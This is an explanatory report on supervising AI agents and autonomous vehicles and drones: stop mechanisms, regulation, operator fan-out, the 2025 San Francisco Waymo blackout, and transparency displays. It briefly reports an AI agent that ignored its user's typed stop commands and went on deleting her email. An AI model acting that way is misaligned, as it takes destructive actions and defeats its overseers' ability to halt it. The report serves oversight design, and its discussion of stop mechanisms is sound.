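Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to let the people overseeing a system intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The safe state is the most demanding part of this requirement, because a button that cuts the power would not be enough for a system that is dangerous without power. The Act leaves developers to work out what a safe state is for their own product.

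An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into certain regulated products. Even then, Article 14 will not directly cover the two failures above, because cars come under separate EU vehicle law and the Act exempts research and development before a product goes on the market.

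The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires their interfaces to give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commanders intended, it must end the engagement or get further instructions from its operator. This fallback is more specific than a general requirement for a stop button because it defines when the weapon must stop without waiting for an order.

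A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The 90 days ended in early September, so a developer should check for a newer version before relying on the 2023 text.

Other American proposals concern AI systems in general. Stan describes a House bill that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system slowed or shut down, and a Senate bill that would leave that decision to the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked the Senate bill in September 2026. That month, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a shutdown mechanism for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. The regular checks are valuable because OpenAI already had an automatic shutdown and it failed.

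### The case for a separate stop mechanism

A stop mechanism is independent if it still works when the agent and the software running it have failed. Summer Yue's typed commands did not stop an agent from deleting her email, but killing its processes did. Cruise's car had a related weakness, because the same software that misread the collision also controlled the car's response.

A backup shutdown can be more or less independent of the agent's own. If each fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a broken network connection, they fail together about once in 900 attempts. A second stop button that sends its message through the same queue as the first adds very little protection. A good backup uses a different connection, takes its information from different sensors or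 logs, and works without the agent's cooperation.

The main objection is that a separate mechanism, because it knows little about the agent's task, may interrupt work that people depend on for their safety. Let p be the probability that the agent is doing harm. If stopping it would prevent that harm, the operator should stop it when

p × harm from continuing > (1 − p) × harm from interrupting sound work

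For a training run, an unnecessary stop might waste £5,000 of computing, while letting a harmful run continue might do £1 million of damage. Staff should then stop the run if there is more than about a 1 in 200 chance that something is wrong. For an agent controlling the air supply in a mine, an unnecessary stop could be as deadly as a malfunction. If so, the operator should stop the agent only when a malfunction is more likely than not. A switch that stopped the agent at every weak alarm would make the mine more dangerous.

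The objection is strong against cutting the power, but much weaker against disconnecting the agent while a simpler controller keeps the machine running. In the mine, the separate mechanism could disconnect the agent and run the fans at a fixed speed. Deep Space 1's team could disconnect Remote Agent in much the same way. Designers have to build and test the simpler controller before deployment. If there is no such controller and no person could take over in time, the agent can't be stopped safely, which is a good reason not to give it the job.

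Stopping an AI model that runs in many places at once also requires reaching every copy. According to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites, large models run across data centres designed to keep working when parts fail, and the company that made the model may not control all of those centres. A company can switch off its own service quickly, but an agent may already have started jobs on other people's computers. Its developers therefore need a record of where it has been working and a way to revoke its passwords and access keys, so that whatever is still running can do less harm.

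## Supervising many agents that need help at the same time

While an operator helps one agent, any others that need help must wait. The delay matters little when requests are rare, so a company can assign one person to dozens of robots or cars. It becomes a much bigger problem when a power cut or storm puts them all off plan at once.

### How many agents one person can manage

Neglect time is how long an agent works acceptably on its own. Interaction time is how long each intervention takes, including the time the operator needs to work out what is happening. Fan-out, the number of agents one operator can manage, is roughly

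neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. While it works, its operator has time to help five others, so the fan-out is 6. If a flood closes half the streets, the robot may work for only 2 minutes at a time and then need 4 minutes of help, because each problem is unfamiliar. Fan-out falls to 1.5, so the operator can no longer manage two robots.

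*Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) uses the same calculation for a different purpose, to find the smallest fleet of robot arms that keeps one person always busy guiding them through parts of their tasks. A company that gives each operator the full fan-out therefore has no spare capacity.

The result depends heavily on the task. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for directing drones, each drone needed its pilot about once every 263 seconds, and taking manual control took about 38 seconds. If every intervention took that long, one pilot could manage about seven drones. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood, who proposed an early version of the ratio, found the benefit of adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight. The paper's own experiments included tasks with no such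 plateau.

### The correction for waiting time

A fan-out of 6 works only if each robot asks for help just as the operator finishes with another. Real requests come at irregular times. If the time a robot works alone and the time it takes to help it vary randomly around averages of 10 and 2 minutes (following exponential distributions, a standard model for random calls), each robot waits nearly 3 minutes on average for its 2 minutes of help, even though the operator is idle about a fifth of the time.

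Researchers later corrected the estimate by adding waiting time:

neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes time in the queue and any delay before the operator notices the problem. It grows with the number of robots, so a planner has to try different fleet sizes until the formula gives the same size they tried. In this example, that size is four robots, each waiting about 1.3 minutes, since 10 ÷ (2 + 1.3) + 1 is about 4.

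Whether four or six is the better number depends on how much disruption a robot causes while it waits for help. A delivery robot waiting on a pavement makes its parcel a few minutes late, whereas a car stopped in a junction blocks other traffic.

An operator's average workload can hide this problem. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle test tubes would take up only 31 per cent of one person's time, but warns that this average doesn't limit how many alerts arrive at once or how long robots wait. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots at once through cluttered scenes. The system waited 15 seconds on average for the person's input, and the robots succeeded slightly less often than when each had the person's full attention. These drawbacks are small given how much more efficiently the operator's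 time was used, but a similar wait could matter more for a vehicle with traffic behind it.

### Why a shared cause breaks a staffing plan

Suppose 200 driverless vehicles each make one request an hour on average, and each request takes one minute to answer. Ten operators can answer 600 requests an hour but receive only about 200. If the vehicles need help independently of one another, the total will be between 172 and 228 in about 19 hours out of 20, so the company appears to have three times the staff it needs.

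Then the traffic lights fail across the city, and each vehicle starts making ten requests an hour. Now 2,000 requests arrive each hour, and the backlog grows by 1,400 an hour. Independent problems average out over a large fleet, but a power cut affects every vehicle in the area at once, so a larger fleet does not smooth out the surge in requests.

In practice, the backlog would stop growing sooner, because a vehicle that has stopped to wait makes no new requests. If each vehicle drives for 6 minutes between requests, more than half the fleet will be stopped within ten minutes. Eventually, each vehicle will drive for 6 minutes, wait for 13 and then spend 1 minute getting help, so 140 of the 200 will be stationary at any moment. The stationary vehicles may also block others, which then need help too.

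Problems with software agents can also share a cause. If ten coding agents use the same password and it expires, all ten stop. Their user can replace the password once instead of handling ten separate requests.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before crossing.

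Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. It gave the following times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
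| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and hurries to park its cars or return them to depots |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, over 96 per cent of which ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), both refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars. There were only 829 cars in the area, so that figure is evidently a misreading of the number of stops.

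The delays also affected people who needed Waymo's help for other reasons. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and that one waited on hold for 53 minutes. At least three cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Transport Topics (2025) reported that a passenger in a stationary car gave up on customer support after about three minutes and walked.

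Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be off the road immediately. Waymo says it told the fleet to pull over and park so that it could return the cars in waves without adding to the congestion.

### Whether the cars or the company failed

Some experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor, also considered whether the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or whether Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo later said that a spike in requests had created a backlog, which suggests that it had too little capacity to handle them. Its account doesn't show how well it sorted the requests.

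Fortune reported that Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who reconstructed the Cruise collision, called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In his view, the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble.

The timeline largely supports him. The cars handled dark signals for about five hours, and the trouble began when requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waymo then took almost an hour to suspend service, which is a long time when a backlog can stop much of a fleet within minutes. Suspending service at noon would have been premature, though, because the cars were still crossing dark signals without notable trouble.

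But the software contributed to the number of requests. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Checks that take little staff time with a few dozen cars can overwhelm the staff when there are hundreds, so the company should have reviewed them as the fleet grew.

To address this, Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and staff can now mark an area as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

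Outsiders still can't check whether Waymo has enough remote assistants. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all the cars were driving, each assistant would cover about 43 of them, and each car could get an average of at most 1.4 minutes of help an hour. The assistants answer requests and don't monitor the cars continuously. The connection delay is a quarter of a second or less each way, so the long delays in December must have come from requests waiting in the queue.

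No published account gives the number of confirmation requests that evening or the average wait. Waymo at first withheld even the number of stops, treating it as confidential at a January meeting (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff help cars. Regulators should require companies to report this figure, along with waiting times during the busiest hours, because nobody can estimate fan-out without it. A California law that took full effect in July 2026 limits one kind of wait by requiring companies to connect emergency crews to a human operator within 30 seconds.

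### One commander and a hundred robots

In November 2021 a team funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, sent drones and ground robots through a mock town at Fort Campbell as part of a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). A single commander in a virtual-reality headset directed the swarm. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answered yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

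On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 physical vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Estimates of 60 or above counted as overload, and 377 of the 12,181 estimates, about 3 per cent, were that high. The average was about 47.

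The overload came in bursts. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the commander began with a plan to launch all 91 physical vehicles at once. Workload peaked at 70 while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked and why others were coming back. The longest overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander tried to count the active vehicles and those that needed new batteries. Commanders usually gave blocked vehicles time to free themselves, in line with neglect benevolence, but this one stepped in early to keep the swarm moving for the visitors.

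The commander could direct so many vehicles because most orders went to groups. The opening plan that day had eight orders, such as surveying a set of buildings, and each went to several vehicles. Software could choose suitable vehicles for an order, and the vehicles planned their own routes. Adams compared the commander to a quarterback choosing a play, according to Oregon State University.

Group commands increase fan-out because one interaction serves many robots. If an order takes 2 minutes and goes to 20 robots, each uses 0.1 minutes of the operator's time. With a neglect time of 10 minutes, fan-out rises from 6 to 101. But the operator gets this increase only while the robots need the same order. An operator with 101 robots in different kinds of trouble has to help them one by one. The bursts of overload at Fort Campbell came when the commander had to work out what had happened to particular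 vehicles.

The workload figures also have serious limitations:

- There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system.
- The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took visual workload from a model of a different task. This is a large gap in a study of people watching a display.
- The noise meter failed for much of the time, and the researchers filled in the missing readings with random values based on the good ones.
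- Stress appeared to raise the estimates of physical workload. The commanders' own ratings of their overall workload were lower, at an average of 33.

Other team members also helped the commander by changing batteries, watching for safety problems and relaying messages. The study didn't compare this setup with a smaller swarm or with a second person sharing every shift, so it can't show how many problems were missed because there was only one commander. It does show that one expert can direct about 100 robots in an exercise that can continue when many robots drop out, which is much less demanding than supervising 100 cars with passengers. In The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, Adams called the work a first step towards such systems, not a final solution.

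*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how a second OFFSET team also tested whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the operator gives even less attention to individual robots. The operator marks areas of interest on a tablet, and the robots divide the exploration among themselves. The reduction in the operator's mental workload had not yet been measured.

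### Comparing the remedies

A company can add staff, send commands to whole groups, answer urgent requests first (triage), or let agents make more decisions themselves. It can also take agents out of service, as Waymo did. The table applies these remedies to the invented fleet of 200 vehicles. The fleet makes 2,000 requests an hour, but its 10 operators can answer only 600.

| Remedy | Effect | Main drawback |
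|---|---|---|
| Raise staff from 10 operators to 34 | They can answer 2,040 requests an hour | In a normal hour they are busy 10 per cent of the time |
| Tell all vehicles about the power cut | If four in five requests are about dark signals, 400 remain | A wrong message misleads the whole fleet |
| Answer the 100 most urgent requests first | Urgent cases wait very little | The total does not fall, and other vehicles wait longer |
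| Let vehicles ask a quarter as often | 500 requests remain | Vehicles make 1,500 decisions an hour without a check |
| Park 150 vehicles | The other 50 make 500 requests | Most of the service stops, and the vehicles need room to park |

Extra staff help with any kind of problem, but employing enough for the worst hour is expensive, and people with almost nothing to do become less attentive. A company with fleets in several cities can reduce the cost by sharing staff among them, since a blackout in San Francisco doesn't increase requests from Phoenix. But the same disaster can affect both the staff and the agents. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

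When many requests share a cause, a group command is the best response, because one correction can remove hundreds of them. Someone has to recognise the cause first, so Waymo's new alert is as important as the message it lets staff send.

Triage takes little effort and is worth having in any case, but the order has to account for how agents affect one another. If six cars are stopped in a line and the front one asked for help last, an operator who answers requests in order of arrival will achieve nothing with the first five answers, because the front car still blocks the others. Smith noticed cars blocking each other in images of the blackout and suggested that treating each car independently could make such jams hard to clear. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the March hearing that it was creating a form of triage.

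Giving agents more authority increases neglect time. In *Plan or not* (2014), an experiment on urban search and rescue, fan-out was 2.30 with a robot that could plan and 1.66 with one that could not. Nobody checks the extra decisions, but this matters less if the check was unreliable. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. An assistant hurrying through a long queue would probably make more such mistakes.

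Waymo's blackout changes, which combine a group command with more authority, are a sensible response to another blackout but much less useful against a different shared cause. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. By the end of the show, Waymo cars had become "immobilized in travel lanes", according to a letter from Lurie quoted in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). Lurie also cited reports that the manual overrides meant for emergency crews had not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup games and the Super Bowl.

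A company can't write a message in advance for every possible cause, so it also needs queue limits that apply whatever the cause. For example, it could stop accepting new rides when the average wait for an answer passes one minute, and start parking cars when it passes two minutes. The limits have to be low because a car needs space to pull over, and on a crowded street that space may be gone before anyone works out what is wrong.

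## Displays that help supervisors of robots and vehicles intervene

An operator has to find out what went wrong with a stranded robot before instructing it. The swarm commander at Fort Campbell was most overloaded when trying to work out what had happened to particular vehicles. Designers use transparency interfaces to speed up this diagnosis. How well these interfaces work depends on what they show and how long the operator has to read them.

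### Three levels of information

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed the SAT model, a guide to what such a display should contain. The model lists what an operator needs to know about an agent at each of Endsley's three stages of situation awareness.

Suppose a drone carrying blood samples to a hospital finds a crane blocking its route, so it hovers and works out a detour. Its operator's screen could show all three levels.

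| Level | What it covers | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and plans | Hovering 2 km from the hospital. Plan: follow the river, then turn north. |
| 2 | Its reasons and constraints | A crane blocks the planned route. The shorter detour crosses a school, and rules forbid flying over schools on weekdays. |
| 3 | What it expects, and how uncertain that is | Arrival 6 minutes late with 15% battery. Chance of an early landing: 10%, because the wind over the river is uncertain. |

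In Endsley's account each stage builds on the one before, but a display can leave out a SAT level. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its predicted outcome. That would be enough to accept or reject the river route, but not to improve on it by telling the drone what to reconsider. The operator may know that the school is closed for the holidays, but would need level 2 to see that this matters.

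Level 2 can also help the operator catch a condition the agent has missed. A display can show only what the agent's model contains, so if a drone had not detected the crane, its display would show a clear route and an on-time arrival. If the display also gave the date of the drone's map, an operator who had heard about the crane could see that the map was too old to include it.

Chen and colleagues want transparency to help operators accept an agent's plans when they are sound and override them when they are not. They do not expect it to raise trust, and a good display of an unreliable agent should lower it. They expect more information to increase workload, since operators have to read it, but the agent can offset part of this by calculating things such as the chance of success for them.

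### Letting the operator correct the reasons

The original model covers only what the agent shows its operator. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, a 2018 review of the laboratory's research, extended it to two-way communication. The operator can change the agent's plan, question its reasons or correct its predictions. The agent needs information about the operator's goals and about which tasks belong to each of them.

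In the blood sample example, the operator could select the rule about schools and mark it as not applying today. The drone would then switch to the shorter detour and show a new arrival time and battery level. A change at one level affects the others, because a new plan brings different constraints and predictions. A wrong prediction also gives the agent a reason to replan.

The case for this extension is strong because an operator gains little from seeing a mistaken reason they can't correct. One of the laboratory's prototypes, a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers, displayed what it inferred the soldiers were doing, so they could see when it was wrong. It did not yet have controls for changing its priorities. The 2018 review also proposed a chat box for corrections, but warned that people would need extensive training unless the agent was good at understanding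 ordinary language. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle. However, the review's experiments only tested information going from the agent to the person, so they support the original model but not the extension.

### Experiments on choosing between plans

Mercado and colleagues tested the three levels in a 2016 experiment that the 2018 review describes. College students managed several uncrewed vehicles defending a base. A simulated agent proposed which vehicles to send and which routes they should take, and the students decided which plan to use. One display gave only the basic plan, a second added the agent's reasons, and a third also included the agent's predictions and their uncertainty.

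The students made the best decisions with the fullest display. They were better at following the agent's advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. They took no longer to respond and reported no extra workload.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment but moved most of the extra information to a panel below the map. They also changed the conditions to separate uncertainty from the other predictions. People again did best with the fullest display, and their workload did not rise, but this time they took significantly longer to respond. Either change could have caused the delay.

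In both experiments, people judged finished proposals and did not have to notice that a vehicle had gone off plan or correct it while it was moving. The results are therefore good evidence for showing reasons and predictions when an agent asks its operator to approve a detour, but much weaker evidence that the same display would help an operator interrupt an agent. Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes, who helped devise the SAT model, were also among Mercado's co-authors, so more tests by other laboratories would be useful.

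The value of showing uncertainty is less clear. In the experiment with the supply robot, people watched a simulated town for threats while keeping track of the robot on a separate display. Adding the robot's predictions to the display helped them understand its reasons and foresee what it would do, without increasing their workload. The improvement was modest. The choice of display accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in how well they understood the robot's reasons. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit. The participants answered questions about the robot but did not direct it.

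By contrast, Helldin and colleagues found in 2014 that information about the accuracy and uncertainty of sensors helped people classify targets correctly, though it slowed their decisions and increased their workload. The difference may be that people classifying a target can act on the uncertainty, for example by looking again, while people who are only watching have no use for it.

### How an extra detail made people less critical

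A recommendation can discourage people from thinking a problem through. In a 1997 flight-planning study that the 2018 review cites, 36 per cent of the people who saw a poor recommendation before exploring the options themselves chose it. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether giving reasons for a recommendation would make people more critical. They hoped the reasons would give supervisors something to evaluate and so reduce the out-of-the-loop problem.

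Sixty people (average age 21) each supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town while watching for threats and answering messages from a commander. Over three half-hour missions, an agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Everyone had enough information to spot the wrong ones without RoboLeader's help, because the commander told them in messages whether a hazard on the map was real or had cleared.

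The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. The first group saw only RoboLeader's recommendation. The second also saw the reason for it, such as a possible bomb on the road. The third saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report behind the reason, for example one hour or six. The percentages in the table are calculated from each group's average number of mistakes.

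| What RoboLeader showed | Good suggestions accepted | Bad suggestions accepted | Trust rating (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 93% | 54% | 58.6 |
| Recommendation and reason | 91% | 19% | 54.4 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 94% | 44% | 61.6 |

People given reasons became much better at telling good suggestions from bad, probably because they could see from the reason which of the commander's messages to check. They still accepted nearly all the good suggestions, so the reasons did not simply make them more suspicious. Adding the age of the report undid more than two thirds of the improvement. Wright and colleagues think the age was ambiguous. People had to decide for themselves whether a six-hour-old report of a bomb still counted, and many seem to have deferred to RoboLeader instead.

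The group that made the best decisions reported the lowest trust, although the difference was statistically significant only when compared with the group shown the age of the report. It also rated its display lowest for usability. A designer who chose between these displays by asking people which they liked or trusted would have rejected the one people made the best decisions with.

The three groups did not differ significantly in workload or overall decision time. This is weak evidence that giving reasons adds no workload or delay, because the simulation paused while people decided, so they could take as long as they liked without the convoy moving closer to the bomb. They could also only accept or reject RoboLeader's route, not tell it that the hazard had cleared and let it plan again.

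In a second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the alternative route, and RoboLeader's explanations listed every hazard and how it had weighed each one. Giving reasons now had little effect on how often people accepted bad suggestions. Adding the age of the reports again seemed to make people less careful, since they performed worse and decided faster.

Individual differences mattered more in this experiment. When RoboLeader gave reasons, people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were not prone to complacency did better than those more prone to it. According to the 2018 review, the reasons appeared to harm the more complacent people more than they helped anyone. Wright and colleagues changed both the map and the length of the explanations, so the comparison can't show which change removed the benefit. People who can compare two routes for themselves may need the agent's reasons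 less, or may find long explanations too much to check.

Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, concluded from this research that short explanations reduced misuse of the agent and that superfluous information hurt performance. It is hard to know beforehand what is superfluous. A careful operator might well ask for the age of a report, for example. It might have helped if RoboLeader had interpreted the age, such as by marking a report as probably out of date, but neither experiment tried this. Designers therefore need to test each added item on cases where the agent is wrong, because all three displays looked about equally effective when RoboLeader's suggestions were good.

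### Explaining before and after the mission

Outside the laboratory, a vehicle does not usually pause while its operator reads. The three entries on the blood drone's screen contain 54 words, which take about 14 seconds to read at four words a second. A hovering drone can wait that long, but a fixed-wing drone flying at 20 metres per second towards a crane 300 metres away would hit it after 15 seconds. Its operator would have about one second to decide on an instruction and deliver it. Showing only levels 1 and 3 would cut the reading time to about 8.5 seconds and leave the operator about 6.5 seconds to respond.

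According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), explanations are likely to affect decisions directly when the operator has enough time to review them. In an emergency too fast for that, the operator has to rely on what they already know about the agent. Designers can therefore present most of the explanation at quieter times.

Before a mission, operators can study how the agent weighs its options and rehearse likely failures. They might learn, for example, that a drone never flies over a school on a weekday, however long the detour. The display can then show only what is unusual about that mission. Afterwards, operators can replay the agent's decisions, compare its predictions with what happened and work out where they should have stepped in. An explanation that was too long to read during the mission may be very useful in this debriefing. If the drone repeats a manoeuvre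 on a later mission, its operator will recognise it without reading an explanation.

This approach works best when the agent stays the same. The National Academies warn that people will find it hard to keep an accurate picture of an AI system that learns and changes. A software update between missions could also make an earlier debriefing misleading. Preparation is least reliable in off-plan conditions, because nobody may have thought to rehearse them. Operators therefore still need some live information about the agent's assumptions. Designers can give them more time to read it by making the agent slow down or hover when it is uncertain.

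In some emergencies, even a well-prepared operator may be too slow. Barnes and colleagues describe an arrangement for incoming missiles in which the operator can override the automation until a critical time limit, after which the defences act by themselves. People then make the important decision in advance, when they set the limit.

### Drawing attention to a few changes

A display can alert supervisors only when something important changes, instead of explaining everything. In *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021) built this into a type of agent whose program explicitly represents its beliefs about the world, the results it should bring about and the tasks it is working on.

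They began with the status of each task. In the programming language they started from, an agent removes a task in the same way whether it has succeeded or failed, so someone watching can't tell which happened. Their version labels every task as pending, active, successful or failed. It also estimates

progress = position of the current step ÷ number of steps in the current plan

A display that measures progress by counting steps shows 75 per cent when an agent is on the third of four steps. If that step fails and the agent switches to the second step of a five-step plan, the figure drops to 40 per cent. The drop is useful because it shows the operator that the agent has changed its plan. The figure is much less reliable as an estimate of the time remaining, because it gives a ten-second take-off the same weight as a 20-minute flight.

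The designers direct attention by writing rules that give the agent a new task when it reaches a certain belief. In the paper's example, a drone with a failing engine lands and parks. Once it believes it has parked, a rule makes it send its coordinates so that someone can collect it. Archibald and colleagues used a model checker, a program that examines every state a modelled system can reach, to prove that once the drone believes it has parked, it will eventually take on the task of reporting its position.

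The proof rules out one way a warning could fail to appear, but "eventually" sets no deadline, and a faulty sensor could keep the drone from forming the belief. The warning also comes too late for an operator who wants to choose the landing site. A rule triggered by the engine fault would let the operator object while the drone was still in the air. Archibald and colleagues did not test their agent with operators and left open which information people most need to see.

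The evidence on whether alerts help people act is better. In the wildfire experiment by Dulchinos and colleagues, far more pilots responded to a failing battery when an assistant reported the rising risk and recommended plays. These pilots were supervising simulated drones in flight, so the result bears more directly on intervention than the experiments on choosing between plans. Because the assistant did both, however, the experiment can't separate the effect of the alert from that of the recommendations.

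Designers must decide beforehand which changes will trigger an alert, a weakness that full explanations share only in part. A drone with rules for engine faults and low batteries may give no warning about a crane. A more general rule would compare the agent's predictions with events and alert the operator to any large mismatch. Deep Space 1's team did something similar by hand with their list of expected commands. The predictions at Level 3 of the SAT model are therefore useful even when nobody has time to read them, because software can check them and alert the operator when one fails.

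### A cockpit display that varies its detail

Some designers combine alerts with explanations that the operator can open when needed. Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) describe one such display in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, which they designed at the German Aerospace Center with advice from fighter pilots. The display is for a pilot who manages several drones from the cockpit while a planning system proposes what the drones should do.

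The design arranges information about a plan in five levels of detail:

1. The expected success of the whole mission.
2. How well the plan meets the mission's objectives, and how much risk it carries.
3. The parts of those two scores, such as timing, efficient use of resources and risk to the pilot's own aircraft.
4. Functions such as flight performance.
5. Physical components such as engines and hydraulics.

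The top three levels are always on the screen, and the pilot can open the other two. Icons are grey when all is well, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one, so a pilot who is busy flying can look only for yellow and red icons.

In one example, a surface-to-air missile system appears near an airfield that the drones are about to attack. Icons for the current plan turn red, and the planning system offers two alternatives. The pilot can compare them side by side, see on a map which drone would go to which target, and check when each task would happen. The pilot can also adapt a proposal, and so has more control than the participants in Wright's experiments, who could only answer yes or no.

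A single score at the top of the display can hide how the system weighs objectives against risk. In another example, a plan meets 60 per cent of its objectives and carries 80 per cent risk, and the display gives its expected success as 40 per cent. Those figures fit a simple average of 60 and 20, where 20 is 100 minus the risk. If the system calculates the score this way, a plan that meets every objective at maximum risk and a perfectly safe plan that achieves nothing would both score 50 per cent. It is therefore essential to keep the separate scores permanently visible, as Ernst and colleagues do.

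Fighter pilots have not yet evaluated the finished display. In earlier simulations of displays built on the same approach, airline and drone pilots identified abnormal states accurately and found the layout clear. Those results support the coloured icons but not the comparison of mission plans. The colours depend on the planning system's assessment, so the icons would stay grey if the system had not detected the missiles.

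### Explanations and responsibility

Explanations can affect both how well people make a decision and how they feel about it. Verhagen (2026) studied this in morally sensitive situations in a Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*. People generally preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy, and they took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the potential consequences.

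An explanation can make an operator feel responsible for a robot's choice without giving them control over it. For example, a rescue robot might explain that searching one room first may leave someone in another room without help, when its operator has no time or means to change the choice. The explanation could then shift blame to a person who could not have prevented the harm. Designers should therefore pair such explanations with a practical way to intervene and enough time to use it.

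Verhagen also distinguishes transparency, which means disclosing information, from explainability, which means clarifying it. The age of RoboLeader's reports was disclosed but not clarified, which may be why disclosing it did so much harm. In the dissertation, Verhagen also found that how people and agents depend on each other influences the effect of transparency and explanations. There was some early evidence that people judge an agent's trustworthiness more accurately when they carry out actions jointly with it, which fits the research on the out-of-the-loop problem.

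The dissertation applies these ideas in a firefighting robot system called TEAMS. Firefighters usually steer such robots through a camera, which is difficult in smoke. TEAMS proposes an intermediate destination, explains the choice and drives there by itself. These short stages are a sensible way to make explanations useful during a mission, because each explanation concerns a single decision that the firefighter can still change. If a stage takes 20 seconds, going to the wrong place and back delays the search by 40 seconds. Verhagen says the system still needs better software, further refinement with users and user training.

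## Interfaces for inspecting and correcting language-model agents

A language-model agent writes as it works, so its operator usually has far more to read than someone supervising a drone. The agent's log lists each tool request, its result and any reasoning the model wrote in between. The log may contain most of what an operator needs to intervene, but it is hard to find that information in time.

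### Why a full log is a poor tool for intervention

Agents can add to a log faster than people can read it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which agents browse the web, run code and handle files while a person supervises. Its agents typically produce a new event every five seconds. At four words a second, a person can read about 20 words before the next event arrives, or about seven if three tasks are running at once.

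Most events in an agent's log don't matter. Suppose an agent is buying a replacement charger for a user who wants one from the manufacturer. The log might contain 60 entries for scrolling, waiting and closing pop-ups, and one for opening a reseller's website after the manufacturer's page failed to load. That entry marks a change of plan, but it looks like all the others. The log also records each action only after the agent has taken it, so if the agent clicks "Buy", the entry appears when the order has already gone through.

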